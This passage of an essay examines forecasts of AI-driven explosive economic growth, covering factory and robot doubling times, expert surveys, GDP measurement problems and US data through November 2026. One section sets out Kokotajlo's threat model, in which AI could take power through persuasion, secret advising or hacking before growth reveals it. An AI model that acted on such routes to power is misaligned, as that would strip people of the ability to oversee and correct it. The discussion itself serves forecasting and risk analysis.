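But Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that help build other robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what would happen if AI and robots could do nearly all the work. They start with the one to three years it takes to build a power station or an advanced factory, not counting the time for permits. If a set of automated factories can build an equal set in two years, and three-quarters of them are used for this, the number of factories grows by 75 percent every two years. That is about 32 percent a year, enough to double the number in about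 two and a half years.

They estimate faster growth for robots. A $100,000 robot that works five times as many hours as a $50,000-a-year employee does $250,000 worth of work a year. After $25,000 in running costs, its earnings could buy a second robot in less than six months.

This holds for the first robots, but by the hundred-millionth, robots would be competing with one another and the price of their work would have fallen. If it fell by nine-tenths, each robot would earn $25,000 a year, barely enough to cover its running costs. Robots would also get cheaper, so the limit might be a long way off, but a payback time calculated at today's wages is a poor guide to how long robots could keep doubling.

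Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, avoids this problem by counting physical goods instead of earnings. He starts with the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and adds data on the machines and buildings each one uses. In his model, robots and computer chips replace the workers. He then uses a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to find how fast the whole system could grow if all its output went toward expanding it.

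| Estimate | What doubles | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, factories | Automated factories | 2.5 years |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, robots | Robots bought with robots' earnings | Less than 6 months |
| Binder, everything reinvested | Physical output | About a year, or less than two with construction delays |
| Binder, half reinvested | Physical output | 20 months |
| Binder, without fossil fuels | Physical output | Nearer two years than one |

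The economy of machines described earlier gives a rough check on Binder's result. In that economy, $100 of machines made $40 of output a year. If investors put all $40 into more machines and nothing wore out, the economy would double in about two years. Binder's economy doubles about twice as fast, probably because it consists mostly of machinery, materials, energy and factories, and does not have to copy the houses, shops and offices that make up much of a country's capital.

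Binder's figure is a maximum for an economy that is already fully automated. He expects the first doubling of total production from today's level to take several years, because robots and the machine tools needed to make them are scarce. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two. He leaves out new technology, which could speed up growth, and the rising cost of extracting raw materials, which would slow it.

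He also assumes that AI and robots can do all the work. He replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone else could move to those tasks. This matches the strictest case in the earlier bottleneck calculations, but it assumes that displaced workers can do the remaining jobs.

### Bacteria and fruit flies

MacAskill and Moorhouse think growth could eventually be much faster, because living things copy themselves in far less time. In ideal conditions, a population of fruit flies can double its mass in less than a week, duckweed in less than two days, and the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* in less than ten minutes. They consider fruit flies the most useful comparison because a fly has a brain, senses its surroundings and moves things around.

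The comparison shows that the laws of physics allow complicated machinery to copy itself within days, but not that factories could do it. A fly larva eats fruit that already contains most of the molecules it needs, while a robot factory has to get steel, copper and chips from mines and other factories all over the world.

Living things also do not keep up these rates for long. A single bacterium that doubled every ten minutes would outweigh the Earth within a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that the natural limits on such growth, such as predators and scarce food, do not seem relevant to an automated economy. But they calculate that using solar panels to raise energy use a hundredfold would take about 20 billion tons of copper, three times as much as geologists have found or expect to find in deposits. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect better mining and substitutes to make up the difference,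 which is possible, but industry would have to develop them as it grew.

### Whether a large sector has ever grown explosively

If growth were about to become explosive, some part of the economy might already show signs of it. Davidson cites a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, who looked for such signs and found none. Davidson accepts this as a reason to doubt that explosive growth will begin within about 20 years, but not to rule it out later. He adds that the rapid growth of machine learning could be an early sign.

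Assuming even 20 years is probably overconfident, because a sector's share of the economy can grow quickly. In the example above, AI grew from 0.5 percent of the economy to more than half in eight years, and for the first two years its effect on total growth looked like an ordinary boom. A sector that later grows explosively has to start small, so economists would not expect to see a large one beforehand.

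American wartime arms production is also a partial exception. It more than doubled in some years while growing to more than a third of the economy, because the government bought the weapons and restricted civilian production to make room for them. AI would have to be the first large sector to grow this way in peacetime by selling things that people chose to buy.

### Predictions of upheaval that failed

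Sceptics have their own reference class of confident predictions that a technology was about to change everything. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In April 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. Extrapolating growth rates has also failed. In the early 1960s, many people expected the Soviet economy to overtake the American one because it had recently been growing faster.

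People have also underestimated change. Binder recalls that Admiral William Leahy assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and Erdil's revenue forecast was several years too slow. Examples of both errors are easy to find, but measuring how often predictions of rapid change fail would require a full list of them, including the ones people forgot because they came true.

There is better evidence that projects take longer than planned. In a 1994 experiment, the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56, about 64 percent longer. Building a robot industry involves thousands of projects that depend on one another, so it would probably overrun as well.

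With an overrun of that size, output would take 64 percent longer to double than Binder's one year, and the economy would still grow by more than 50 percent a year. Growth would fall to 2 percent only if doubling took 35 years.

Simon was wrong about when machines would be able to do the work, not about how fast factories could build them. Binder's calculation begins only after AI can do everything a worker does, and he says nobody knows whether that will be in 2030 or 2050. The history of failed predictions is therefore a good reason to distrust an early date, but it is weaker evidence about how fast the economy would grow once such machines existed.

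## How forecasters turn these records into predictions

A forecaster has to decide how much weight to give the 2 percent record and the long-run record. Davidson described the choice as three stories. The standard story extends the 2 percent record, and the explosive story extends the long-run record until growth passes 30 percent a year before 2100. The ignorance story makes no definite prediction. It holds that nobody should rule out another rise in growth rates, because they have risen a great deal in the past and nobody fully understands why.

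Davidson started from the ignorance story. He relied more on the 2 percent record for near dates because its data are better. For distant dates he relied more on the long-run record, which contains more than a hundred periods of 75 years, while the 2 percent record contains only two. Changes too slow to matter over five years also have time to add up over 75.

Stating the probability of each story is more useful than averaging their growth rates. If the standard story of 2 percent growth has a 70 percent chance and the explosive story of 30 percent growth has a 30 percent chance, the average is 10.4 percent, which neither story predicts. After considering theory and objections, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 30 percent. He also considered stagnation highly plausible, so his forecast included more than these two outcomes.

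Davidson wrote his report partly to check a forecast by Cotra. Her draft estimates gave a 50 percent chance by 2050, and an 80 percent chance by 2100, of AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30 percent a year. Strong economic reasons to expect 3 percent growth for the rest of the century would have ruled this out, but Davidson found none. He concluded only that economics gives no good reason to dismiss her forecast. His own estimate for 2100 is 30 percent, far below her 80 percent, and his slightly higher growth threshold probably explains little of the gap.

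### How long an unbroken record lasts

The length of the 2 percent record can itself provide a rough estimate of how likely it is to end. In the 18th century Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for events that have not happened yet, now known as the rule of succession. Suppose that every year has the same unknown chance of a break in the growth trend. Suppose also that, before looking at the record, a forecaster considers every value of that chance from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. After n years without a break, the chance of at least one in the next m years is

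m / (n + m + 1)

With 150 years of steady growth, the chance of a break in the next 25 years is 25/176, or about 14 percent. The chance of one in the 74 years to 2100 is 74/225, or about 33 percent.

This is only an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Philippon dated the last break in American productivity to 1933, and counting from then leaves only 93 unbroken years. Statisticians also often start from an assumption named after Harold Jeffreys, which favours yearly chances of a break near 0 or near 100 percent. A long unbroken record rules out the high values, so this assumption makes a break less likely than Laplace's does. Philippon's own estimate of half a percent to 1 percent a year is based on breaks that did happen.

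| Assumption | Chance of a break in 25 years | Chance of a break in 74 years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, 150 unbroken years | 14% | 33% |
| Laplace's rule, 93 unbroken years | 21% | 44% |
| Jeffreys's assumption, 150 unbroken years | 7% | 18% |
| Half a percent a year | 12% | 31% |
| 1 percent a year | 22% | 52% |

None of these figures shows the direction or size of a break. A fall to 1 percent growth would count as a break, and so would a rise to 3 percent or 30 percent. Someone who thinks upward and downward breaks are equally likely would halve the 33 percent to get the chance of an upward break, and small rises might account for most of that chance.

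The rule also treats every year alike, so it ignores anything special about the years ahead. A forecaster who expects transformative AI in the 2030s has a reason to expect a break then, and counting past years doesn't account for that. Economists also picked the American record in hindsight, so its 150 unbroken years are weaker evidence that the trend will continue than they seem.

### Several methods under one name

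People might use the phrase "outside view" for applying Laplace's rule, extending a trend line, comparing AI with electricity, trusting a panel of experts, or doubting any forecast that sounds strange. In a 2021 essay, *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued that the phrase had come to cover too many methods. Research on forecasting supports predictions from well-chosen sets of similar cases, but people claim the same authority for quite different methods. He suggested that they name the method instead of using the phrase.

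This is good advice for forecasts of economic growth, because the methods fail in different ways. Extending the 2 percent trend works only while its causes continue. A comparison with electricity works only if AI is similar enough to it. Forecasts from economists who expect 2 percent growth add evidence only if those economists know something beyond the trend. If they made their forecasts by extending the trend, using both counts the same evidence twice.

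### What growth economists expected

The best survey of growth forecasts to 2100 that Davidson could find strongly supports the standard story. On average, the experts expected world income per person to grow by 2.1 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. They all saw at least a 90 percent chance that average growth would stay below 5 percent.

Strictly, those answers would allow each expert to believe in a 9 percent chance of explosive growth. Davidson thought this unlikely, because the answers fitted a bell curve that would make the chance far less than 1 percent. But he gave three reasons for caution:

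- Few economists specialise in forecasts this long, and the experts rated their own expertise at only about 6 out of 10.
- The survey showed them growth data for 1900 to 2000 and began with a warm-up question about recent American growth. They saw nothing about the long-run record or about how AI might raise growth.
- Nobody asked them about explosive growth, or about any outcome they considered less than 10 percent likely.

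Another problem is that the survey asked about average growth, which can hide a late acceleration. If income grew by 2 percent a year for 67 years and then by 30 percent a year for eight, the average over the 75 years would be about 4.7 percent. An expert who expected explosive growth in the 2090s could therefore still have predicted an average below 5 percent. Few experts probably had this in mind, but the survey is weaker evidence about a late acceleration than about an early one.

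### The 2026 survey

A newer survey included direct questions about AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The AI experts were 27 people from AI companies and 25 policy researchers. Superforecasters are people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average.

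Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts. Only 147 finished, and the researchers excluded some of those for not meeting the selection criteria. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Adjusting for this changed the growth forecasts little, but the researchers could not adjust for the possibility that people with unusual views on AI were more or less likely to take part.

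Respondents forecast the yearly growth of total American GDP for 2025 to 2029 and for 2045 to 2049. They first forecast without assuming any particular rate of AI progress, then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by the end of 2030. The table gives the median answers. Its last column gives the growth rate that respondents thought had a one in ten chance of being exceeded.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall view | 2045–2049, overall view | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress | One in ten chance of more, rapid AI progress |
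|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 7.1% |

These are rates for total output, not income per person. The economists' 2.5 percent is about one percentage point higher than the two official forecasts that Karger and colleagues found for the late 2040s, which are 1.3 and 1.6 percent. Part of that difference could come from AI replacing the gains that schooling and a growing workforce used to provide. The economists may therefore expect AI to raise growth even though their forecast is close to the recent American rate, which was about 2.4 percent a year from 2021 to 2025.

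They also expected AI to improve a good deal. On average, they gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Their median forecasts for growth in the late 2040s were 2.0 percent with slow progress, 2.8 percent with moderate progress and 3.5 percent with rapid progress. Weighting these by the probabilities gives 2.6 percent, very close to their overall forecast, so their answers are consistent.

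The economists most often explained their modest forecasts by saying that AI would spread slowly and unevenly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and lower immigration, as well as shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Superforecasters relied mainly on past growth rates.

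Not everyone reasoned this way. One economist who forecast 3.5 percent growth for 2025 to 2029 wrote that factories took 50 years to switch to electricity, but that AI would spread faster and then speed up research. The economist also saw at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe by 2050, and gave 20 percent growth as the best case. A superforecaster thought there was a 40 percent chance of human extinction if artificial general intelligence arrived, and recorded that as growth of minus 100 percent. Someone who expects AI to be either wonderful or fatal can therefore report an unremarkable median, so the table does not show such views.

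The choice of years is a bigger weakness. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the period 2025 to 2029 ends before then, and nobody had to forecast growth between 2030 and 2044, when rapid progress might have its largest effect. Suppose growth rose to 15 percent a year in the 2030s, multiplying output fourfold, and settled back to 3 percent by 2045. That path would match the economists' forecasts for both periods almost perfectly. One economist wrote in the survey that growth would be fastest while firms were adopting AI and would then fall back. Another expected most of the effect to be over within 25 years.

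Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may also have relied too heavily on the historical data, which the survey showed prominently next to the questions. Psychologists call this anchoring. The survey Davidson used had the same problem, since it showed experts data from the 20th century and nothing earlier. We can't tell from either survey how large the effect was. A simple way to measure it would be to show half the respondents the long-run record instead.

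### Whether rapid progress means transformative AI

If the economists' 3.5 percent is a forecast about transformative AI, it is strong expert opinion against explosive growth. The rapid scenario, as described, comes very close to the definition of transformative AI.

In the scenario that Karger and colleagues gave respondents, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by the end of 2030. No freelance programmer, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform it. AI researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months. Robots can fix the plumbing in any home and do the most dexterous work in advanced factories. An ability counts only if AI can match people's present cost and reliability.

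The scenario describes what AI can do, but not how widely people use it. The instructions warned that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties could delay adoption. They also didn't specify how many robots existed, so a respondent could imagine one excellent and affordable model that factories had only begun to produce. Slow adoption is a reasonable explanation for low growth in 2031, but less so in 2045.

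The economists' other answers suggest that many of them pictured something much milder. Under rapid progress, they expected people to use generative AI in 62 percent of working hours in 2050, two decades after it had become better than people at most mental work. They expected unemployment of 6 percent, and 55 percent of adults in the labour force, compared with 59 percent under slow progress. High employment alone doesn't show what kind of AI they pictured, because people might keep working at lower wages even if machines could do their jobs, but together the answers describe AI that mostly helps workers.

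The size of the growth forecast supports the same conclusion. If growth follows the economists' rapid path instead of their slow one for 25 years, output ends up about 40 percent higher. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, GDP would rise by about 48 percent if all the mental work that people now do became free and unlimited, provided the displaced workers moved to other jobs. The economists' forecast is therefore reasonable for AI that takes over office work, but it includes almost no extra growth from the robots or from research that goes hundreds of times faster.

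Respondents' written explanations support this reading. Karger and colleagues report that those who departed from the scenario usually assumed faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics. Economists who took the replacement of workers more seriously also expected more growth. About a quarter of the economists forecast growth of at least 5 percent for 2025 to 2029 under rapid progress. This group expected only 47 percent of adults to be in the labour force by 2050, compared with 58 percent for the rest.

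The survey is good evidence that economists do not expect explosive growth from the AI they consider likely. It is much weaker evidence of what they would expect from AI that could replace most workers, because many of them seem not to have imagined such AI.

### The range of published forecasts

Published growth forecasts differ far more than the survey's medians do. Cunningham lists 14 forecasts from March 2023 to September 2025, with effects from 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year. His two highest figures are total growth rates, so the extra growth is about 2 to 3 points less. The list includes work by economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, who estimated AI's effect on American productivity over ten years.

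| Forecast | Effect of AI on yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points more |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.15 points more |
| OECD economists | 0.25–0.6 points more |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68–1.3 points more |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points more |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 points more |
| Korinek and Suh | Total growth of 18% |
| GATE | Total growth of 30% |

The median of the full list is about 0.7 points, counting each range as its midpoint. No forecast falls between 2.8 and 18 points. The lower forecasts mostly estimate how much AI will improve existing work over the next decade, while the higher ones assume that AI will eventually do nearly everything.

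Several of the twelve forecasts below 3 points share inputs, so they are less of a consensus than they may appear. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, assumed that AI would raise productivity growth by 1.5 points a year, based partly on a Goldman Sachs estimate, and then calculated the effect on GDP. IMF economists estimated a gain of 0.2 points for Europe using almost exactly the same inputs as Acemoglu. An estimate for the euro area also used his method, and Penn Wharton used his figure for the share of tasks that firms could profitably automate. If that figure is wrong, every forecast that uses it will be wrong too.

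The forecasts also measure different things, which explains some of the disagreement between the lower ones. Some give TFP and others give output per worker, which rises by more. The OECD economists' range of 0.25 to 0.6 points for TFP becomes 0.4 to 0.9 points for output per worker.

The heads of AI companies usually give higher numbers than economists, though they rarely present them as careful forecasts. In May 2025 Amodei described to Axios a possible future with 10 percent annual growth and 20 percent of people out of work. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called 20 percent annual growth in developing countries a dream scenario. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that the real benchmark for AI would be the world economy growing at 10 percent, but he did not predict that AI would meet it.

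Ten percent is about four times recent American growth, but only a third of Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. In the survey, about a quarter of the AI experts gave 10 percent or more as their central forecast for the late 2040s if AI progresses rapidly. The executives know more than most economists about what their next models can do, but not about how fast hospitals or builders will use them. They also have products to sell and investors to persuade.

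### Whether people disagree about AI or about economics

Cunningham, quoted by Karger and colleagues, thinks this range mostly reflects different expectations about AI: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." If he is right, Acemoglu and Korinek would forecast similar growth once they agreed on what AI could do and when.

Karger and colleagues tested this with their survey and reached the opposite conclusion. They used each economist's low, middle and high forecasts to estimate how likely that economist thought each possible growth rate was. They then combined these estimates and divided the total variance, a measure of how widely the possible growth rates are spread, into four parts. For growth in 2045 to 2049, the parts were as follows.

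| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth, given the speed of AI progress | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth, given the speed of AI progress | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the speed of AI progress | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about the speed of AI progress | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in the forecasts comes from individual economists' stated uncertainty. More than 98 percent of the disagreement between economists is about how AI would affect the economy, and hardly any is about how fast AI will improve.

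The last share is so small because the economists agree that even rapid progress would add only about a percentage point to growth. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 5 percent chance and another gives it 25 percent. Both expect growth of 3.5 percent if it happens and 2.4 percent if it doesn't. Their forecasts, weighted by these chances, differ by only 0.2 points. If both expected 30 percent growth under rapid progress, the same disagreement about AI would put their forecasts 5.5 points apart.

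The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a fixed group of experts surveyed every month, answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, and its answers give some support to the survey's conclusion. The panel's economists gave rapid progress a median chance of 20 percent, twice the median among economists in the main survey. Their overall growth forecast for the late 2040s was 3 percent, half a percentage point higher than in the main survey. But they also forecast about half a point more growth within each scenario, so their greater confidence in rapid AI progress explains little of the difference.

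The scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but not in 2050, a flaw in the method that matters most for the distant forecasts. One economist wrote that the state of AI in 2030 would have very little bearing on its state in 2050, and another expected all three scenarios to reach the same level by then. If two economists agree about AI in 2030 but disagree about its abilities in 2045, the calculation counts this as a disagreement about economics.

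Karger and colleagues also discuss the possibility that two people could imagine different AI abilities under the same scenario. They think this had little effect, because respondents who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same way. But if many respondents discounted the robots, we can learn little from the survey about the effects of AI that can also do physical work.

Cunningham is more convincing about the published forecasts, since most of the gap between Acemoglu's 0.07 points and Korinek and Suh's 18 percent comes from how much work each expects AI to do. But the survey shows that describing very capable AI to economists does not lead them to forecast 18 percent, or even 5. Either they doubt the economy could change that fast, or they do not really accept the description.

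Karger and colleagues could separate these explanations by specifying the share of today's work that AI does in 2040, its cost, and the number of robots in use, then asking economists to forecast growth for every five-year period until 2060. An economist who still answered 3.5 percent would disagree with Korinek about economics. If the answer rose to 15 percent, the original disagreement would have been mostly about AI.

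## What GDP can show, and what it showed through 2026

Nearly all of these forecasts are for growth in real GDP. To calculate it, statisticians cannot simply add haircuts to laptops, so they work out how much each kind of output grew after removing price changes, then average these growth rates, weighting each by its share of spending. If people spend 90 percent of their money on services that grow by 1 percent and 10 percent on computing that grows by 50 percent, real GDP grows by 5.9 percent.

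The shares change, so American statisticians keep updating the weights and link each period's growth to the next, a method called chain-weighting. A good that becomes nearly free loses most of its weight, and then even enormous growth in its output adds little to GDP growth.

Suppose people buy 10 videos at $10 each and 45 haircuts at $20 each, for a total of $1,000. Over ten years, AI raises video output a hundredfold, by the same percentage each year. The price of a video falls to a tenth of a cent, so people spend $1 on 1,000 videos. The number and price of haircuts stay the same. The next table assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, as in the earlier examples.

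| Year | Videos made | Video's share of spending | Growth of real GDP that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 6.6% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 25 | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 100 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.07% |

Real GDP rises by about 12 percent over the ten years. Statisticians would have reported that the economy grew elevenfold if they had valued every video at the original $10, and by 0.1 percent if they had used the final price. The first figure is too high because nobody would pay $10 each for 1,000 videos, and the second is too low because the first few extra videos were worth nearly $10. Chain-weighting is a sensible compromise because it values each extra video at roughly its price when it appeared.

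The result also depends on what people want. If they had kept spending a tenth of their money on video, the same hundredfold increase would have raised real GDP by about 60 percent. This is the Baumol effect again, here caused by the way statisticians add up output.

### Comparing economies that make different things

Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, told Epoch AI's podcast that real GDP "is not a quantity". He imagines a second United States that is identical to the real one, atom for atom, in 1950 and again in 2025. In between, things happen in a different order, with the iPhone coming out in 1971 and the microwave oven in 2006. Even with perfect measurement, real GDP could grow by a different amount in the second country.

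Measured growth in real GDP can differ even when an economy starts and ends with the same quantities of every good. Suppose an economy makes only wine and beer, and the output of each grows tenfold. In one history, wine output grows first and beer output later, each while its drinkers have most of the money and it makes up 80 percent of spending. Real GDP rises about 40-fold. In another history, each drink's output grows while its drinkers are poor and it makes up only 20 percent of spending, and real GDP rises 2.5-fold.

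Real economies do not swing this far. But Trammell points out that the order of events matters unless everyone has the same unchanging tastes and spends the same fraction of income on each good whether rich or poor. In fact, poor people spend a much larger share of their income on food than rich people do. His interviewer, Anson Ho, replied that the work done in moving an object also depends on its path, yet physicists still call work a quantity. That is a fair point about the word "quantity", but it does not make a comparison between two distant years more reliable.

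New goods cause another problem. Trammell imagines that the Golden Horde, a Mongol khanate, consumed nothing but horses. People would rather have five horses than one, but no number of horses would give them the life of a middle-class American today. If statisticians count ten horses as twice as much consumption as five, then with enough horses the Horde's measured consumption could pass the American figure, even though its people would still live worse.

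New goods matter little to the 2 percent record from one year to the next, because most of what people buy this year was also on sale last year, but they matter a good deal over 150 years. American income per person rose 17-fold between 1870 and 2014, but no one in 1870 could have bought an antibiotic at any price, so the 17-fold figure does not compare two amounts of the same thing. The steady average also hides very fast growth in particular technologies, such as computing, whose share of GDP shrank as their prices fell. AI could therefore change daily life a great deal while measured growth stayed near 2 percent a year.

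The early part of the long-run record suffers less from this problem, though it has others. Roodman's figures before 1700 mostly count people living near subsistence, and if the number of farmers doubles while each eats the same food, output doubles under any weighting. Joining that period to the present is harder. Growth clearly rose from almost nothing to a few percent a year, but the exact shape of the curve depends partly on how statisticians value goods that did not exist for most of that time. Forecasts that extend the curve to a particular year, as Roodman's model does, are therefore sensitive to those valuations.

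Trammell thinks measured growth could even stay modest for a while after machines take over all work. A new good is rare and expensive at first and makes up a tiny share of spending. Its share rises as the price falls and people buy much more of it, then shrinks once they have nearly all they want, as happened with food. Goods in the middle of this cycle dominate GDP at any given time. If AI made one good after another almost free, but the next, more complicated one was always hard to make, slow-growing goods would keep most of the weight in GDP.

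He does not expect this to hold growth near today's rate indefinitely, and he thinks growth about ten times as fast as today's is more likely than not within five decades. But the possibility makes low GDP growth weaker evidence against rapid technological change.

### Whether growth would give any warning

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wanted forecasters to stop using the phrase "outside view", has also argued that GDP is a poor guide to how soon AI will transform the world and how fast. He cares most about the point at which people lose most of their ability to prevent an AI catastrophe. AI needs certain abilities to raise growth, and perhaps quite different ones to bring about that point. Each effect also follows the abilities after its own delay. He sees no reason for the two to arrive together, and suggests several ways in which the loss of control could come first:

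- To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. A single system that cost a million dollars a day to run could still be worth having as the secret adviser to a political faction.
- New products need designs, tests and factories, and they have to compete with established firms. Conquest can be quicker. Hernán Cortés took about two years to conquer the Aztec empire.
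- Rival governments might keep their best AI to themselves, so that little of it was for sale.
- AI built for persuasion could damage public debate so badly that governments could no longer agree on how to control AI.
- Destruction may be easier than growth. Kokotajlo counts dozens of groups that could already cause an existential catastrophe and none that could accelerate the world economy.

As a precedent, he also pointed out that European powers had taken over large parts of the Americas and the East Indies by 1700, when world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend. Fast growth came more than a century later.

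A reader objected that growth in Europe was already unusual by then. Britain's population grew by 0.14 percent a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39 percent a year from 1500 to 1700. Even the earlier rate was high by ancient standards. If the world's population had grown that fast from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have multiplied about 4,000-fold, while the usual estimates put the actual increase nearer 50-fold. Kokotajlo accepted that the precedent supported him less than he had thought. This is a good reason to watch growth in the leading countries as well as the world total.

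His general argument still holds, because it needs only one of his scenarios to be plausible. It is weaker where AI would need a lot of physical equipment to take control. Millions of robots, or the factories to make them, would show up in investment and industrial production as companies built them. National accounts also include weapons, which is partly why American GDP grew so fast in the Second World War. Even an AI that a government kept secret would need chips, buildings and electricity. But an AI that gained power through persuasion, or by breaking into existing computers, might not show up in these figures at all.

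To detect the physical kind of change, it therefore helps to follow electricity use, industrial production and the output of robots and chips as well as GDP. In a physical count, a kilowatt-hour or a robot counts the same however far its price falls. Indexes of industrial production weight products by value, but they leave out most services, so a surge in manufacturing shows up more clearly in them than in GDP. American industry has shown no such surge so far. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Productivity and Costs*, found that manufacturing output grew by only 0.2 percent a year between late 2019 and the second quarter of 2026. But factories abroad make much of the equipment for AI, so American figures alone could miss the start of a build-up.

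If machines were about to replace workers, the share of income going to the machines' owners should be rising. Nordhaus tested for this and several related changes and found none. Trammell updated the measures and found them just as flat. He compares this method to forecasting the weather by looking out of the window to see whether it is raining.

To get an earlier warning, he traces each dollar spent on a product back through its supply chain to see how much goes to workers and how much to owners of capital. If the workers' share fell to zero, the product could be made without any human labor. For semiconductors, the split has long been about half and half. The detailed figures come out only every five years, so this warning might also arrive late.

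### The American figures up to November 2026

On 29 October 2026, the US government reported that real GDP had grown at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter. On 25 November, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the figure to 4.3 percent. A separate measure, which adds up incomes instead of spending, grew at 4.4 percent.

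An annual rate is how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year, so the economy grew by about 1.1 percent in those three months. The quarters before it were much weaker. The figures below come from the official estimate, Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026) and Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

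| Quarter | Growth of real GDP, annual rate |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.2% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2.5% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.3% |

Over the four quarters together, the economy grew by about 2.3 percent. Population growth makes the figure per person lower.

The November revision also shows how much real GDP depends on prices. According to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026), the increase in investment came mostly from software, mainly because officials had revised their estimates of software prices. When statisticians lower those estimates, the same spending counts as more software. They will publish a third estimate of GDP on 23 December, so the figure could change again.

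GDP can rise simply because more people are working, so productivity is a better guide to whether people are getting more done with AI. The standard American measure is output per hour in nonfarm businesses. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the latest figures, and Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), in Polish, gives revised figures for 2024 and 2025.

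| Period | Growth of output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity has grown 0.7 percentage points a year faster since late 2019 than in the period before, which matches the median effect in Cunningham's list of forecasts. The match doesn't show that AI has delivered what forecasters expected, because the faster period began three years before ChatGPT existed and the slower one includes the long recovery from the 2008 financial crisis. Productivity growth has only returned to its post-1947 average. It was also higher in 2024 than it has been since, although people have used AI more each year.

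The latest productivity figures came out before the GDP revision and will probably be revised up. If all the extra output came from businesses and hours stayed the same, productivity growth over the year would be about 2.4 percent instead of 2.1. Average growth since 2019 would hardly change.

Workers' share of business income has fallen, which is one of the signs of acceleration that Nordhaus looked for. It was 52.9 percent in the second quarter of 2026, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported as the lowest since its records began in 1947, and about the same in the third quarter. However, over the year to the second quarter, the prices businesses charged rose by 4.7 percent, while labour costs per unit of output rose by only 1.4 percent. Fuel prices were rising sharply at the time, so inflation may explain part of the fall, and a few quarters of unusual prices cannot show that machines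 are replacing people.

### Building AI and using it

AI can raise GDP because companies spend money building it, or because people who use it produce more. The spending is easier to see. In the first estimate for the third quarter, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent, the fastest since 2020. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4 percent and spending on software at 9.6 percent.

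Much of this equipment comes from abroad. If an American company buys a $10 million server from Taiwan, investment rises by $10 million, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract, so the purchase itself adds nothing to American GDP. The wages of the builders who put up the data centre do count, and so does whatever the server later helps to produce. Rainey notes that imports of computer chips surged in the third quarter, and that data centre construction displaced some home construction, which fell at a rate of 3.3 percent.

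The four largest technology companies planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, about $315 billion more than the year before. The increase equals about 1 percent of American GDP, so by a rough calculation it would add about one percentage point to growth that year if they spent it all in the United States on American goods, or half a point if half went on imports. Building abroad and higher prices would reduce that contribution, and spending by other AI companies would add to it.

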